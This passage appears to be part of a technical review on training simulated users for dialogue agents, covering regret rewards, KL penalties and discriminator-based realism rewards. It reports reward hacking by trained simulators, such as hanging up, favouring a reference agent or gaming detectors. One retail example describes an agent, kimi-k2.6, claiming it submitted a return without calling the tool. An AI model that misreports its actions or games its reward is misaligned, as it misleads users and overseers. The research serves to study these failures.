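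Full SEAD's completion rate was 16.8 points higher than that of the run with the trained user. Freezing the user accounts for 12.5 of those points, random profiles for 2.5 and adaptation for 1.8. (Dai and colleagues also describe the 16.8 points as a relative improvement of 47.7%, which coincidentally matches the completion rate in the third row.) They report costs for 1,000 calls. If each completion rate also comes from 1,000 calls, the margin of error on a difference between two rates is about 4.4 points. The gain from freezing is much larger than that, but the gain from adaptation is well within the margin, so this experiment doesn't establish that co-evolution helped the agent.

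It is harder to tell how much damage the trained user did to the agent. Dai and colleagues don't give the user's reward formula or state which user they tested the agent with when its rate was 35.2%. If they used the trained user, the low rate may partly reflect a more hostile user. A user that accepted half of all offers would have produced a rate near 50%, so either the test used a different user or the trained one refused more often than it accepted.

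Another measurement suggests that something besides the simulated user had also broken. The agent had to estimate the owner's cooperation, emotion and trust, and Dai and colleagues scored its accuracy from 0 to 1. The agent scored 0.156 in the run with the trained user, below the minimum of 0.5 it would have scored by always guessing the middle of each scale. With the frozen user and no profile sampling, it scored 0.450 with a standard deviation of zero, which looks more like a default value than real estimates.

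Even the 52.0% result is narrow, because it covers one sales task and the simulated owner decides whether each call succeeded. GPT-5.1 assigned the humanness scores after seeing human-annotated examples. Dai and colleagues report no test with real restaurant owners or a different simulated user, so the agent may have learned what persuades Qwen2.5-14B in particular.

### Other cases of collapse

Few other studies report a trained user that accepts or refuses regardless of what the agent does. MASP's bargaining seller comes close, since Liu and colleagues found it conceding for poor reasons. An earlier study, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), trained language models to negotiate over a set of items. Self-play improved the models greatly under cooperative and mixed rewards, but under a strictly competitive reward they improved very little and tended to overfit.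 These results fit the idea that models learn conversation poorly from purely competitive rewards, although the study doesn't attribute the overfitting to arbitrary refusals.

A shared reward causes the opposite problem by making the user too compliant, as *DIAL* (2025) also warns. Freezing the user prevents both problems but lets the agent exploit the user. Yu and colleagues call this problem "simulator collapse" and trace it to the narrow range of behaviour in a prompted language model.

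Developers can also train the simulated user first, with a different reward, and freeze it before the agent starts learning. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with the frozen simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held for all nine user models that the agents had not trained with.

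## How can a difficult user be kept fair?

An agent's failure with a difficult simulated customer is worth training on only if a better agent would have avoided it. Designers can check whether the customer kept to its assigned goal, supplied the necessary information and behaved plausibly. They can also check whether a competent agent could have succeeded with that customer.

Neither check can replace the other. Suppose the jacket customer's instruction mistakenly names a card that wasn't used to buy the jacket. The customer's conduct is fine, because they ask politely and consistently for a refund to that card. But no agent can succeed, because the shop refunds only the original card. Another customer might write "4127 the the unjacket refund". No real person talks like that, but a strong agent might still work out the request and complete it.

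### Rules for the customer's conduct

StressSim, which Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio describe in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), searches for the most difficult customer who still behaves acceptably. Its purpose is testing, but a trainer could use the same rules. A language model produces each of the customer's messages in three steps:

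1. A goal tracker splits the customer's goal into parts, such as returning the jacket and getting the money back on the card. It labels each part as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
2. A planner reads these labels and the conversation, then decides what the customer does next. It chooses which details to give, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to end the chat.
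3. A writer turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan, so it can't pursue a strategy of its own.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These describe tactics, such as giving details late, but not the facts of the task, which the simulator supplies separately.

After a conversation, language models judge whether it was valid. The customer must have stated or confirmed every necessary detail before the agent supplied it. The customer must also pass five yes-or-no judgements: they sound like a real customer, don't contradict earlier statements, don't block progress after reasonable clarification, don't repeat the same request excessively, and genuinely pursue the assigned goal. Failing any of these judgements makes the conversation invalid, but a frustrated, cautious or confused customer can still pass.

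The planner's score is

$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1 - C)$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ of the task, $m$ is the number of parts, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid. With the penalty $\beta$ set to 5, a valid conversation scores between −1, when the agent completes everything, and 0, when it completes nothing. A customer who hangs up at once makes the agent fail but scores −5.

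StressSim improves the planner by running several versions of the planner's instructions against the agent. A language model reads the conversations, the parts the agent failed and any breaches of the rules, then rewrites the best valid versions. The highest-scoring versions, old and new, go on to the next round. The search lasts four rounds, uses 20 conversations per task, and starts afresh for each task and agent.

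Sharma and colleagues report a small trade-off from raising the penalty, $\beta$. For one agent on MultiWOZ, raising it from 2 to 10 increased the share of conversations that were valid on the first attempt from 90% to 98%, but made the customers less difficult. The penalty's size may not be the cause. Their published algorithm scores each version on one conversation, so any $\beta$ above 1 ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one, and penalties of 2 and 10 would select the same versions. The rewriting model also receives the score, which could make some difference, but with 50 tasks the increase in valid conversations is only four.

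### What the rules caught and missed

The table compares StressSim with an ordinary prompted customer on pass^4, the chance that four separate attempts at a task all succeed. The percentages in brackets are the share of conversations that were valid on the first attempt.

| Agent | Tasks | Ordinary customer | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | τ-bench retail | 0.320 (96%) | 0.100 (100%) |
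| gpt-5.6-sol | τ-bench retail | 0.296 (96%) | 0.112 (100%) |
| kimi-k2.6 | τ-bench retail | 0.320 (90%) | 0.000 (92%) |
| gpt-5.4-nano | MultiWOZ | 0.532 (92%) | 0.168 (96%) |

StressSim made gemini-3.8-flash less reliable, but the agent could still serve most of the customers. On the retail tasks, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 58.8% to 38.4%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts fell only from 78.8% to 66.8%.

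All these success rates come from valid conversations. When the judge rejects a conversation, StressSim discards it and tries again, up to 15 times per task, until it has five valid ones. This keeps hang-ups out of the results, but it can hide an agent's mistakes. If the agent closes the chat without asking for the order number, the customer may never have given it, and the judge may reject the conversation. The effect is probably small, because at least 90% of StressSim's conversations passed on the first attempt in every setting.

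Two people checked the judge on 100 conversations, about half of which it had rejected. On whether a conversation was valid, the judge's agreement by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.68 with one person and 0.84 with the other. The two people's agreement with each other was also 0.84. Agreement was lowest on whether the customer had supplied every necessary detail, where the judge tended to reject conversations that people accepted.

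Even when a conversation satisfies the rules, it can be unclear whether the user or the agent was at fault. In one of the MultiWOZ failures that Sharma and colleagues publish, the user has just booked a restaurant for Sunday. The user then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?", meaning a train but not mentioning one. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. A careful agent would have asked what the user meant, but a person could easily have misunderstood the message too. The agent is clearly at fault in a retail example, where kimi-k2.6 tells the customer that it has submitted a return but never called the return tool.

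Testing a second agent with the same customers helps to settle such doubts. StressSim optimised retail customers against gemini-3.8-flash, which succeeded on 38.4% of single attempts with them, compared with 58.8% with ordinary customers. When gpt-5.6-sol served the same optimised customers, it succeeded on 52.4% of single attempts, compared with 48.0% with ordinary ones. So the optimised customers were difficult for gemini-3.8-flash in particular, and another agent could serve them about as well as ordinary customers.

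### Regret compares the agent with a better one

This comparison can also serve as the simulated user's reward. If $S(a,u)$ is the success rate of agent $a$ with user $u$, and $r$ is a reference agent, the agent's estimated regret is

$$\text{regret}(u) = S(r,u) - S(a,u)$$

A user that no agent can help has a regret of zero, because the reference agent fails too. True regret uses the best achievable score instead of the reference agent's score.

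*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced regret as a training reward for an adversary that designs mazes. An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failures walls off the goal, much as a simulated customer with that reward learns to hang up. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains three networks: the adversary, the agent and a reference agent. The adversary places the walls, the goal and the starting point, and both agents try the maze. The regret is how much more the reference agent scores than the agent. The adversary and the reference agent receive the regret as their reward, and the agent receives its negative.

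Four simulated customers each want to return a jacket. The first is straightforward. The second gives details only when asked and changes the subject. The third insists on a refund to the wrong card. The fourth flips a coin to decide whether to confirm the return. The table shows the reward each would receive under different reward functions, where $p$ is the agent's success rate.

| Customer | Agent's success | Reference agent's success | Failure reward, $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Regret |
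|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Evasive | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | **0.50** |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0 |

Rewarding the simulator when the agent fails favours customers whose requests are impossible to satisfy. Rewarding it with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, favours customers who accept or reject the agent's work at random. Of the three rewards, only regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score, favours evasive customers, whom the agent can learn to handle.

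*No Regrets* (2024) calls $p(1-p)$ "learnability" and uses it to select tasks that an agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. In two simple settings, the task with the highest learnability is also the one with the largest expected improvement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose in building training tasks, but the coin-flipper shows that they can differ greatly. Learnability measures how much the results vary, whatever the cause, while regret measures how much of the failure another agent avoids.

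Regret also improves on the worst-case guarantee that Barlier and colleagues wanted. If even one possible customer can't be helped, every agent's worst result is zero, and by that standard a rude agent is as good as a skilled one. A minimax-regret agent instead keeps its largest avoidable shortfall as small as possible:

$$a^* \in \arg\min_a \max_{u,\,r}\,\big[S(r,u) - S(a,u)\big]$$

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent minimizes its maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the reference agent jointly make the best response to it. They also prove that a minimax-regret agent succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and every success is worth clearly more than any failure. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, so these results describe what PAIRED aims for.

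Maximizing regret can also make the tasks gradually harder. Suppose success in the jacket conversation earns 1 point and each turn subtracts 0.02. The reference agent scores 0.90 with a simple customer who takes five turns and 0.60 with a complicated one who takes 20. If the agent fails with both and scores 0, its regret is 0.90 with the simple customer and 0.60 with the complicated one. The adversary therefore chooses the easiest customer that the agent can't yet handle, and has to choose a harder one once the agent has learned.

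In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against the failure-only adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. In a second experiment, adversaries pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the failure-only adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible. These results support using regret as the adversary's objective, but the agents were small networks in simulated physical worlds, and neither experiment involved dialogue.

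### A customer can favour the reference agent

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a PAIRED adversary that appeared to distinguish the agent in training from the reference agent. It applied stronger forces to the first and made the task easier for the second. This increased the difference in their scores without giving the agent in training a fair test.

A simulated customer replies turn by turn, so it sees how each agent writes and can treat the reference agent and the agent in training differently. If the reference agent always begins with "Certainly!", the customer can learn to give the order number only after reading that word. The estimated regret is then close to 1, but only because the customer refuses to cooperate with the agent in training. A maze adversary can't favor one agent this way if it finishes the maze before either agent enters.

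PAIRED also gives the user and the reference agent a shared reward, so the two could develop a private language that the agent in training can't follow. Freezing the reference agent prevents it from helping to create one, but the user can still exploit the reference agent's habits.

One solution is to use regret only to choose the customer's profile, before either conversation starts, and to keep the model that plays the customer frozen, as SEAD does. That model then can't learn to treat the two agents differently, because the reward never updates its weights.

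### Other problems with regret

When the reference agent is weak, estimated regret can miss useful customers. If the agent being trained and the reference agent both succeed 30% of the time with a customer whom the best possible agent would satisfy 80% of the time, the estimated regret is zero but the true regret is 0.5. Computing true regret requires finding the best possible policy for every task, which *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes as generally intractable. A strong commercial model could be the reference agent for a small agent, but a developer training one of the strongest models has nothing better to compare it with.

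The estimates are also noisy, and PAIRED's method of reducing the noise would be risky with a simulated customer. Dennis and colleagues run each agent several times on the same task, then subtract the trained agent's average score from the reference agent's best score. Suppose each agent has four conversations with the coin-flipper. The reference agent succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so its best score averages 0.94, while the trained agent's average is 0.5. The estimated regret averages 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

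By the same calculation, the evasive customer starts with an estimated regret of 0.70. Once the agent learns to satisfy that customer 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.40, below the coin-flipper's, so the estimator makes the coin-flip exploit possible again.

Averaging both agents' scores removes this bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With four conversations per agent, the coin-flipper gets an estimated regret of 0.5 or more about one time in seven. If a trainer generates many customers and keeps those with the highest estimates, it will keep some coin-flippers by chance.

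Running the reference agent roughly doubles the number of conversations. In Qian and colleagues' set-up, it would add another 1,024 conversations per training step. If the reference agent also learns, as in PAIRED, the trainer has to update a third model.

Finally, regret can't guide the simulator's choice of customers once the agent performs as well as the reference agent on every one. All the regret estimates are then zero, even if both agents still fail half the time.

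Training can also get stuck on regret that no agent can remove. Two customers might both write "The jacket doesn't fit", answer no questions, and leave after the agent's first action, though one wants a refund and the other an exchange. An agent that knew which customer it had would always succeed, but an agent that can't tell them apart succeeds half the time on average, so its regret is 0.5. A simulator that always picks the highest regret would keep returning to these two and ignore a customer with a regret of 0.4 from whom the agent could learn. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) analyses a similar case in which two tasks with unavoidable regret make all the others irrelevant to the minimax calculation.

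### Matching difficulty without a reference agent

Because of the cost of a reference agent, several systems use the agent's own success rate and add other safeguards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train one language model to write tool-use tasks while another learns to solve them. The task writer produces whole tasks and doesn't play a user. Its reward is

$$R = \exp\!\big(-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2\big)$$

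where $\hat p$ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of related tasks, and $\beta$ here sets how sharply the reward falls away from 50%. Since $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p-\tfrac12)^2$, this reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability. Guo and colleagues then fine-tune the task writer on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards and excluding every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target.

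A batch can meet the target success rate even if none of its tasks are useful. If half the tasks are trivial and the other half are impossible, the agent succeeds on 50% of the batch, and the task writer gets the full reward. But repeated attempts at each task all have the same result, so the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. Measuring each task's success rate separately would prevent this but would require more attempts.

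Small samples blur the target as well. With eight attempts, only a score of exactly four out of eight falls within 0.1 of 50%. A task with a true success rate of 50% gets that score 27% of the time, and a task with a rate of 30% gets it 14% of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two tasks in the wrong order is at most

$$4\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2 n\Big)$$

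where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the distances of the two true success rates from the target and $n$ is the number of attempts at each task. For true rates of 50% and 30%, it takes 493 attempts to bring this bound below 5%. The bound is cautious and far fewer attempts would often be enough, but it gives no assurance at the eight or so attempts that trainers can usually afford.

The method still worked well on its benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter agent's average score across five tests rose from 33.0 to 53.6, and its success rate on the generated tasks rose from 14% to between 40% and 60%. On a validation set, the agent scored 12.3% higher than one that practised on new tasks from an untrained task writer, which is the best evidence that adapting the difficulty helped. The comparison provides little evidence about long conversations, because Guo and colleagues scored each step or turn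 separately on some of the benchmarks.

*Tool-R0* adds a safeguard against impossible tasks. Its task writer gets no difficulty reward if the solver fails all eight attempts, and the full reward for any success rate from 25% to 75%. The broad range allows for sampling noise. Programs also check that the tool in the model answer exists, that the answer includes all the required inputs, and that the question mentions their values. Removing the difficulty reward lowered the solver's average score from 47.8 to 43.5, and freezing the task writer lowered it to 41.7.

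The rule against eight failures also excludes some fair tasks. A solver that completes a task 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Testing the task with a reference agent could help show whether it is hard or impossible, which can't be determined from the solver's failures alone.

A success rate also doesn't show which skill a task requires. *SearchMaster* (2026) points out that a search agent's success rate measures whether its answer was correct, but not whether finding the answer took more than a shallow lookup.

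### Requests that someone can fulfil

Designers can rule out many impossible requests before any conversation begins. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) generates each task from records already in a shop's or airline's database. A program first draws precise requirements from these records, such as returning a particular item from order 4127. It then replaces the codes with a description a person might give, such as "the order with the jacket and the leather shoes", and checks that only one of the customer's orders fits. The simulated customer receives the description, and the program keeps the precise requirements as a checklist.

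After the conversation, the program compares the agent's tool calls with the checklist. It accepts any valid route to the required result and deducts points for unnecessary actions. Since no language model judges success, a customer can't raise or lower the agent's score by sounding reasonable.

Even when a request is solvable, the simulated user can prevent the agent from completing it. The agent that Chen and colleagues used to generate training data completed 74.0% of its tasks with Gemini-3-Pro as the customer, but only 38.7% with Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B, the weaker simulator, often mistook a clarifying question for the end of the task and closed the chat. This affected the agent in the same way as if an adversarial reward had trained the simulator to end chats early.

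These faults may also have harmed later training. A 4-billion-parameter agent that imitated successful conversations reached 51.2% on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Further reinforcement learning with Qwen3-235B as the only simulated customer lowered its score to 46.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower and weaker simulator, but they didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with a better one.

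*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests solvability by giving the solver extra information. One language model plays two roles. The proposer starts from a known answer and searches for documents from which to build a difficult question, and the solver has to find the answer by searching. The proposer is rewarded more when the solver fails, so it could increase its reward by writing questions that have no clear answer. To prevent this, the solver is first given the proposer's documents and tries each question, and the system keeps only the questions the solver answers correctly.

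The proposer also found a way to pass this check with unfair questions. If its documents covered five people, it could write, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver could answer by comparing those five people when given the documents, but not when searching the whole collection. Lu, Wen and colleagues therefore added irrelevant documents from other questions to the check. The solver's accuracy on simpler questions was 49.5% without any check, 58.5% with the original check, and 60.0% with four irrelevant documents added. Adding seven reduced it to 57.8%, probably because they interfered with the solver's answers during the check.

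A trainer could check a simulated customer in much the same way, by giving the agent the customer's hidden instruction and seeing whether it can complete the refund. This check needs no stronger reference agent. It would catch the instruction with the wrong card, but not a customer who has a sensible instruction and never says yes.

### Regret for language-model users

No published study seems to have trained a language-model user on regret. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both policies and environments in a zero-sum game, but its adversary designs environments and doesn't hold conversations.

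*ROTATE* (2025) is closer, because it uses regret to generate teammates. It trains an agent to cooperate with teammates it hasn't met, while a generator searches for those with whom the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Maximising regret alone can produce incompetent teammates that do badly with any agent, so the generator may use only teammates that meet a minimum standard of competence. A simulated customer rewarded for regret would probably also need a separate rule for its conduct, since it can treat two agents differently in ways that a maze can't.

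## How can a simulated user be kept realistic?

A simulated customer can keep to its goal and answer every question but still not sound like a real customer. For example, it might reply to each request with three polished paragraphs, and an agent trained on those replies gets no practice with messages like "doesnt fit want my money back". StressSim uses a judge to assess whether the user sounds like a real customer, but no written rule can list everything that makes a message sound human. Trainers therefore also compare the simulated user with a reference model or with recordings of real people, and penalise it for becoming less like them.

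### How much a KL penalty protects

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, and how much realism it protects depends on its coefficient, $\beta$. Let $y$ be a way of behaving through a whole conversation. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the reference model's probability of behaving that way, and $d(y)$ for the agent's failure rate with a customer who does. A customer that earns a reward for the agent's failures and pays the penalty maximises

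$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,d(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by $e^{d(y)/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{d(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{d(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this equation for $d(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

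The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best the customer can do.

Suppose the reference model cooperates in 70% of conversations, is vague in 25% and hangs up in 5%. The formula gives these shares after training:

| Behaviour | Agent fails | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
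| Cooperative | 10% | 70% | 60% | 29% | 0.2% |
| Vague | 40% | 25% | 29% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Hangs up | 100% | 5% | 11% | 42% | 98.6% |

Hang-ups about double under a strong penalty, and almost every customer hangs up under a weak one. The share of vague customers, the ones worth training on, peaks at only about 31%, near $\beta = 0.46$. At lower values, more customers hang up instead.

The penalty is much better at preventing nonsense than at preventing a customer from always hanging up. Real people sometimes hang up, and the reference model does so one time in 20. A customer who always hangs up therefore receives a penalty of $\beta \log 20$, or 0.30 at $\beta = 0.1$. That leaves a score of 0.70, compared with 0.22 for behaving exactly like the reference. A string of odd words that the reference model would write one time in a billion receives a penalty of 2.07, which is more than the customer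 could ever gain from it.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the customer learns only from behaviour it tries. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within a group, which at least roughly doubles the weight of a pass-or-fail reward relative to the penalty. A published coefficient therefore doesn't correspond directly to a column of the table. Still, the published coefficients are small: Liu and colleagues used 0.05 to 0.10 in MASP, and UserLM-2.0 and UserLM-R1, both described below, used 0.001. At 0.001, the penalty for even the one-in-a-billion string is only 0.02.

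A KL penalty also can't make a simulator more realistic than its reference. If the reference is a prompted assistant, the penalty pulls the simulator back towards the polite, complete messages of a soft user. MASP avoids this because its reference is the imitation-trained simulator.

### Real people as the reference

A discriminator makes it possible to use the recordings themselves as the reference. Suppose a trainer shows a classifier equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. If $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ are the probabilities with which people and the simulator produce a conversation $u$, the best possible classifier estimates the chance that $u$ is real as

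$$D(u) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(u)}{p_{\text{real}}(u)+p_{\text{sim}}(u)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D(u)}{1-D(u)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(u)}{p_{\text{sim}}(u)}$$

Averaged over simulated conversations, the right-hand side is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{sim}}\,\|\,p_{\text{real}})$. Rewarding the simulator with these log-odds therefore amounts to a KL penalty for differing from real people.

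The equation holds only while the classifier is up to date, because $p_{\text{sim}}$ changes with every update to the simulator. If the classifier stays fixed, training moves the simulator towards whatever behaviour the classifier scores highest, whether or not people behave that way.

Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) trained a user simulator and a discriminator at the same time in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*. The simulator played a user looking for a restaurant and chose that user's dialogue acts. Its reward was the discriminator's estimate of how likely the acts were to have come from a real user. They compared it with a simulator trained only to predict the recorded acts.

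The adversarially trained simulator matched the recordings less well than the ordinary one, with an F-score of 34 against 49 for predicting what the real user did next. But its behavior varied more, with an average entropy of 2.21 against 1.55. Keizer and colleagues then trained restaurant agents with each simulator and tested every agent with all the simulators. Agents trained with the adversarially trained simulator succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for agents trained with the ordinary one.

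Nearly all of that difference came from tests with one hand-written, agenda-based simulator, which counted for half of the overall average. With it, the two sets of agents scored 88.7% and 72.7%. With the neural simulators, they scored 77.2% and 76.4%. Keizer and colleagues note that the hand-written simulator can get stuck in a loop, which exaggerates differences between agents. When people talked to the agents, in about 200 conversations for each set, they reported getting the information they wanted 88.2% and 86.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents trained with the hand-written simulator scored 88.5%.

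Greater variety doesn't fully explain the results either. Two other adversarial simulators, which had first spent longer learning from the recordings, also varied more than the ordinary simulator and predicted real users about as well. The agents trained with them did worst of all, at about 65%.

### UserLM-2.0

Developers can fine-tune a language model on the user's side of real chats, as Naous and colleagues did for UserLM-8B in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). Such a model writes much more like a person than an assistant model prompted to play the user, but it wanders off its task or leaves the conversation too early. Gul and colleagues designed UserLM-2.0 to write like a person and stay on task until the end.

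They began with 199,249 multi-turn conversations between people and chatbots. Language models extracted the user's goal from each and split it into sub-goals. Gul and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the users' messages, then trained it with GRPO in conversations of up to five user turns with a fixed assistant. The reward for a conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big)$$

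- **Quality** is 0 if the simulator copies out its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts talking like the assistant. Otherwise it is 1.
- **Coverage** is the share of sub-goals that the simulator's messages convey, according to a language-model judge. The judge has a detailed list, while the simulator receives only a vaguer summary, so paraphrasing its instructions earns little.
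- **Naturalness** is 1 if a discriminator gives the messages at least a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.
- **Termination** adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 for leaving too soon.

Suppose the jacket customer has four sub-goals. If it conveys three, sounds real and ends the conversation too early, it scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. If it conveys all four and ends the conversation properly but sounds like a machine, it scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.20. If it copies out the instruction, it scores 0, even if the copy is complete.

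The discriminator is a small model with 395 million parameters that reads the user's messages and the goal. It doesn't read the assistant's replies, because their style would reveal which conversations were simulated. In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its simulated examples come from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, which should make it harder for the simulator to regain high rewards with behavior the discriminator has already learned to detect.

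In the main test, each simulator had four conversations on each of 2,000 goals. A conversation was valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals, and at least one of three detectors classified it as human. The first detector was a discriminator trained to recognise that simulator, the second was trained on all the simulators together, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing.

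| Who plays the user | Sub-goals conveyed | Passes at least one detector | Chance of being real, by its own detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
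| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 96.4% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. A hundred valid conversations cost an estimated 11 cents with UserLM-2.0 and about $205 with GPT-5.6-Sol. About half, or slightly less, of the improvement over SFTUser-14B came from better fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

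Reinforcement learning mostly helped the simulator stick to its task. The simulator conveyed more of the goal and ended 83% of conversations itself, up from 63%. The evidence on naturalness is mixed. The share of conversations that passed at least one detector rose slightly, and Pangram's average score rose from 51% to 59%. But for the strictest detector, which was trained on the simulator's own output, the average estimated probability that a conversation was real fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. The simulator had evidently developed new patterns that a newly trained discriminator could learn to detect, even though retraining was supposed to remove them.

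Training with a poor naturalness reward made conversations less realistic than training with none. Without a naturalness reward, 42.0% of conversations passed at least one detector, compared with 11.3% when a fixed discriminator supplied the reward, and 14.0% and 24.5% with two kinds of language-model judge. The simulator trained with the fixed discriminator had settled into a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled that discriminator.

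The gap between simulated and real users also widens as goals become more complex. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91% of goals with one sub-goal but only 13% of those with seven, compared with 82% for real conversations with seven. It used a median of 59 words per sub-goal, while people used 34. All these conversations were ordinary chats with no tools or database. Gul and colleagues tested the simulator with automatic detectors rather than human judges, and didn't measure whether agents learn more from it.

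### Other ways to reward realism

*DIAL* uses the log-odds from the equation above, with data from a mental health chatbot. After each message, a discriminator estimates the chance that the user is real, and the message's reward is the change in the log-odds. A message that makes the conversation look much more artificial gets a large negative reward, so the method can identify which message revealed that the user was simulated.

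The researchers then work in rounds instead of rewarding the simulator continuously:

1. They train a new discriminator on conversations from the latest simulator.
2. They find the two lowest-scoring messages in the simulated conversations and sample eight alternatives for each.
3. They pair alternatives that the discriminator finds convincing with ones that it doesn't.
4. They train the simulator to prefer the convincing ones, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs and needs no running reward.

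Because the pairs stay fixed during each update, the simulator is less able to exploit weaknesses in the discriminator. Over three rounds, the rate at which human judges picked the real conversation from a pair fell from 67% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The judges were team members who knew the simulators' typical behavior, so they were fairly hard to fool.

*DIAL* also includes a test of more practical use to developers, which checks whether an agent that struggles with the simulator also struggles with people. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between mistake rates with simulated and real users was 0.53 before the adversarial rounds, 0.82 after the second and 0.78 after the third. These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 chatbots. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.53, and from 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of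 0.82.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, replaced the trained discriminator with a large language model. Their method, Turing-RL, shows the judge a person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the real message and a simulated one. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated message seems more human. The reward is

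$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

With the cap at 5, the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human to the judge than the real human does. In early runs without the cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge this way.

People then took the same test, with 600 judgements for each simulator and type of text. On chatbot conversations, they picked the Turing-RL message as the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only imitated people. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so Turing-RL was a clear improvement on Reddit. On chats, the imitating simulator was already close to 50% and Turing-RL overshot it, which may be a milder form of the problem the cap was meant to prevent.

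This success seems to contradict Gul and colleagues' finding that language-model judges make a simulator less natural, but the two groups rewarded different things. Turing-RL's judge assessed one message at a time alongside the person's own history, and a separate penalty discouraged messages of the wrong length. Gul and colleagues' judges assessed whole conversations, in which pacing and length can also reveal a simulator. The groups also measured success differently, and a discriminator trained on thousands of Turing-RL messages might find regularities that a person comparing two messages would miss.

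### Realistic and difficult at once

The user simulators in UserLM-2.0, *DIAL*, Turing-RL and the work of Keizer and colleagues all learn from rewards that don't depend on whether the agent succeeds. Such rewards can correct a simulated user that is too easy on the agent, but they don't make users more difficult as the agent improves.

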